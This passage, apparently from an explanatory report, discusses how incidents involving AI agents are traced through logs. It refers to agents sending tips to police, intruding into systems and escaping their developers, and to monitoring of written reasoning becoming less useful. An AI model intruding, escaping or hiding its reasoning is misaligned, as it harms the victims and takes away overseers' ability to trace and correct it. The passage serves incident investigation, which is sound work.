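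A receiving system's log can show that someone submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police at a certain time, but probably not that the sender was an AI model, or why the model sent it. To find out why, an investigator has to go back to the developer's prompts and tool calls. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise bases judgements about an AI system on its actions, outputs and other available evidence together, and warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. Reading a model's written reasoning is an obvious candidate, but a server's record of an upload will be just as informative if models stop writing their reasoning down.

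Someone also has to read the log. The two organisations that learned of their incidents from Anthropic may have had good records of what its models did. Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of actions once it knew to look for an intrusion. A developer that discovers an escape can make the victim's search much easier by supplying the exact times, addresses and accounts its agent used, so that the victim can compare them with its own records.
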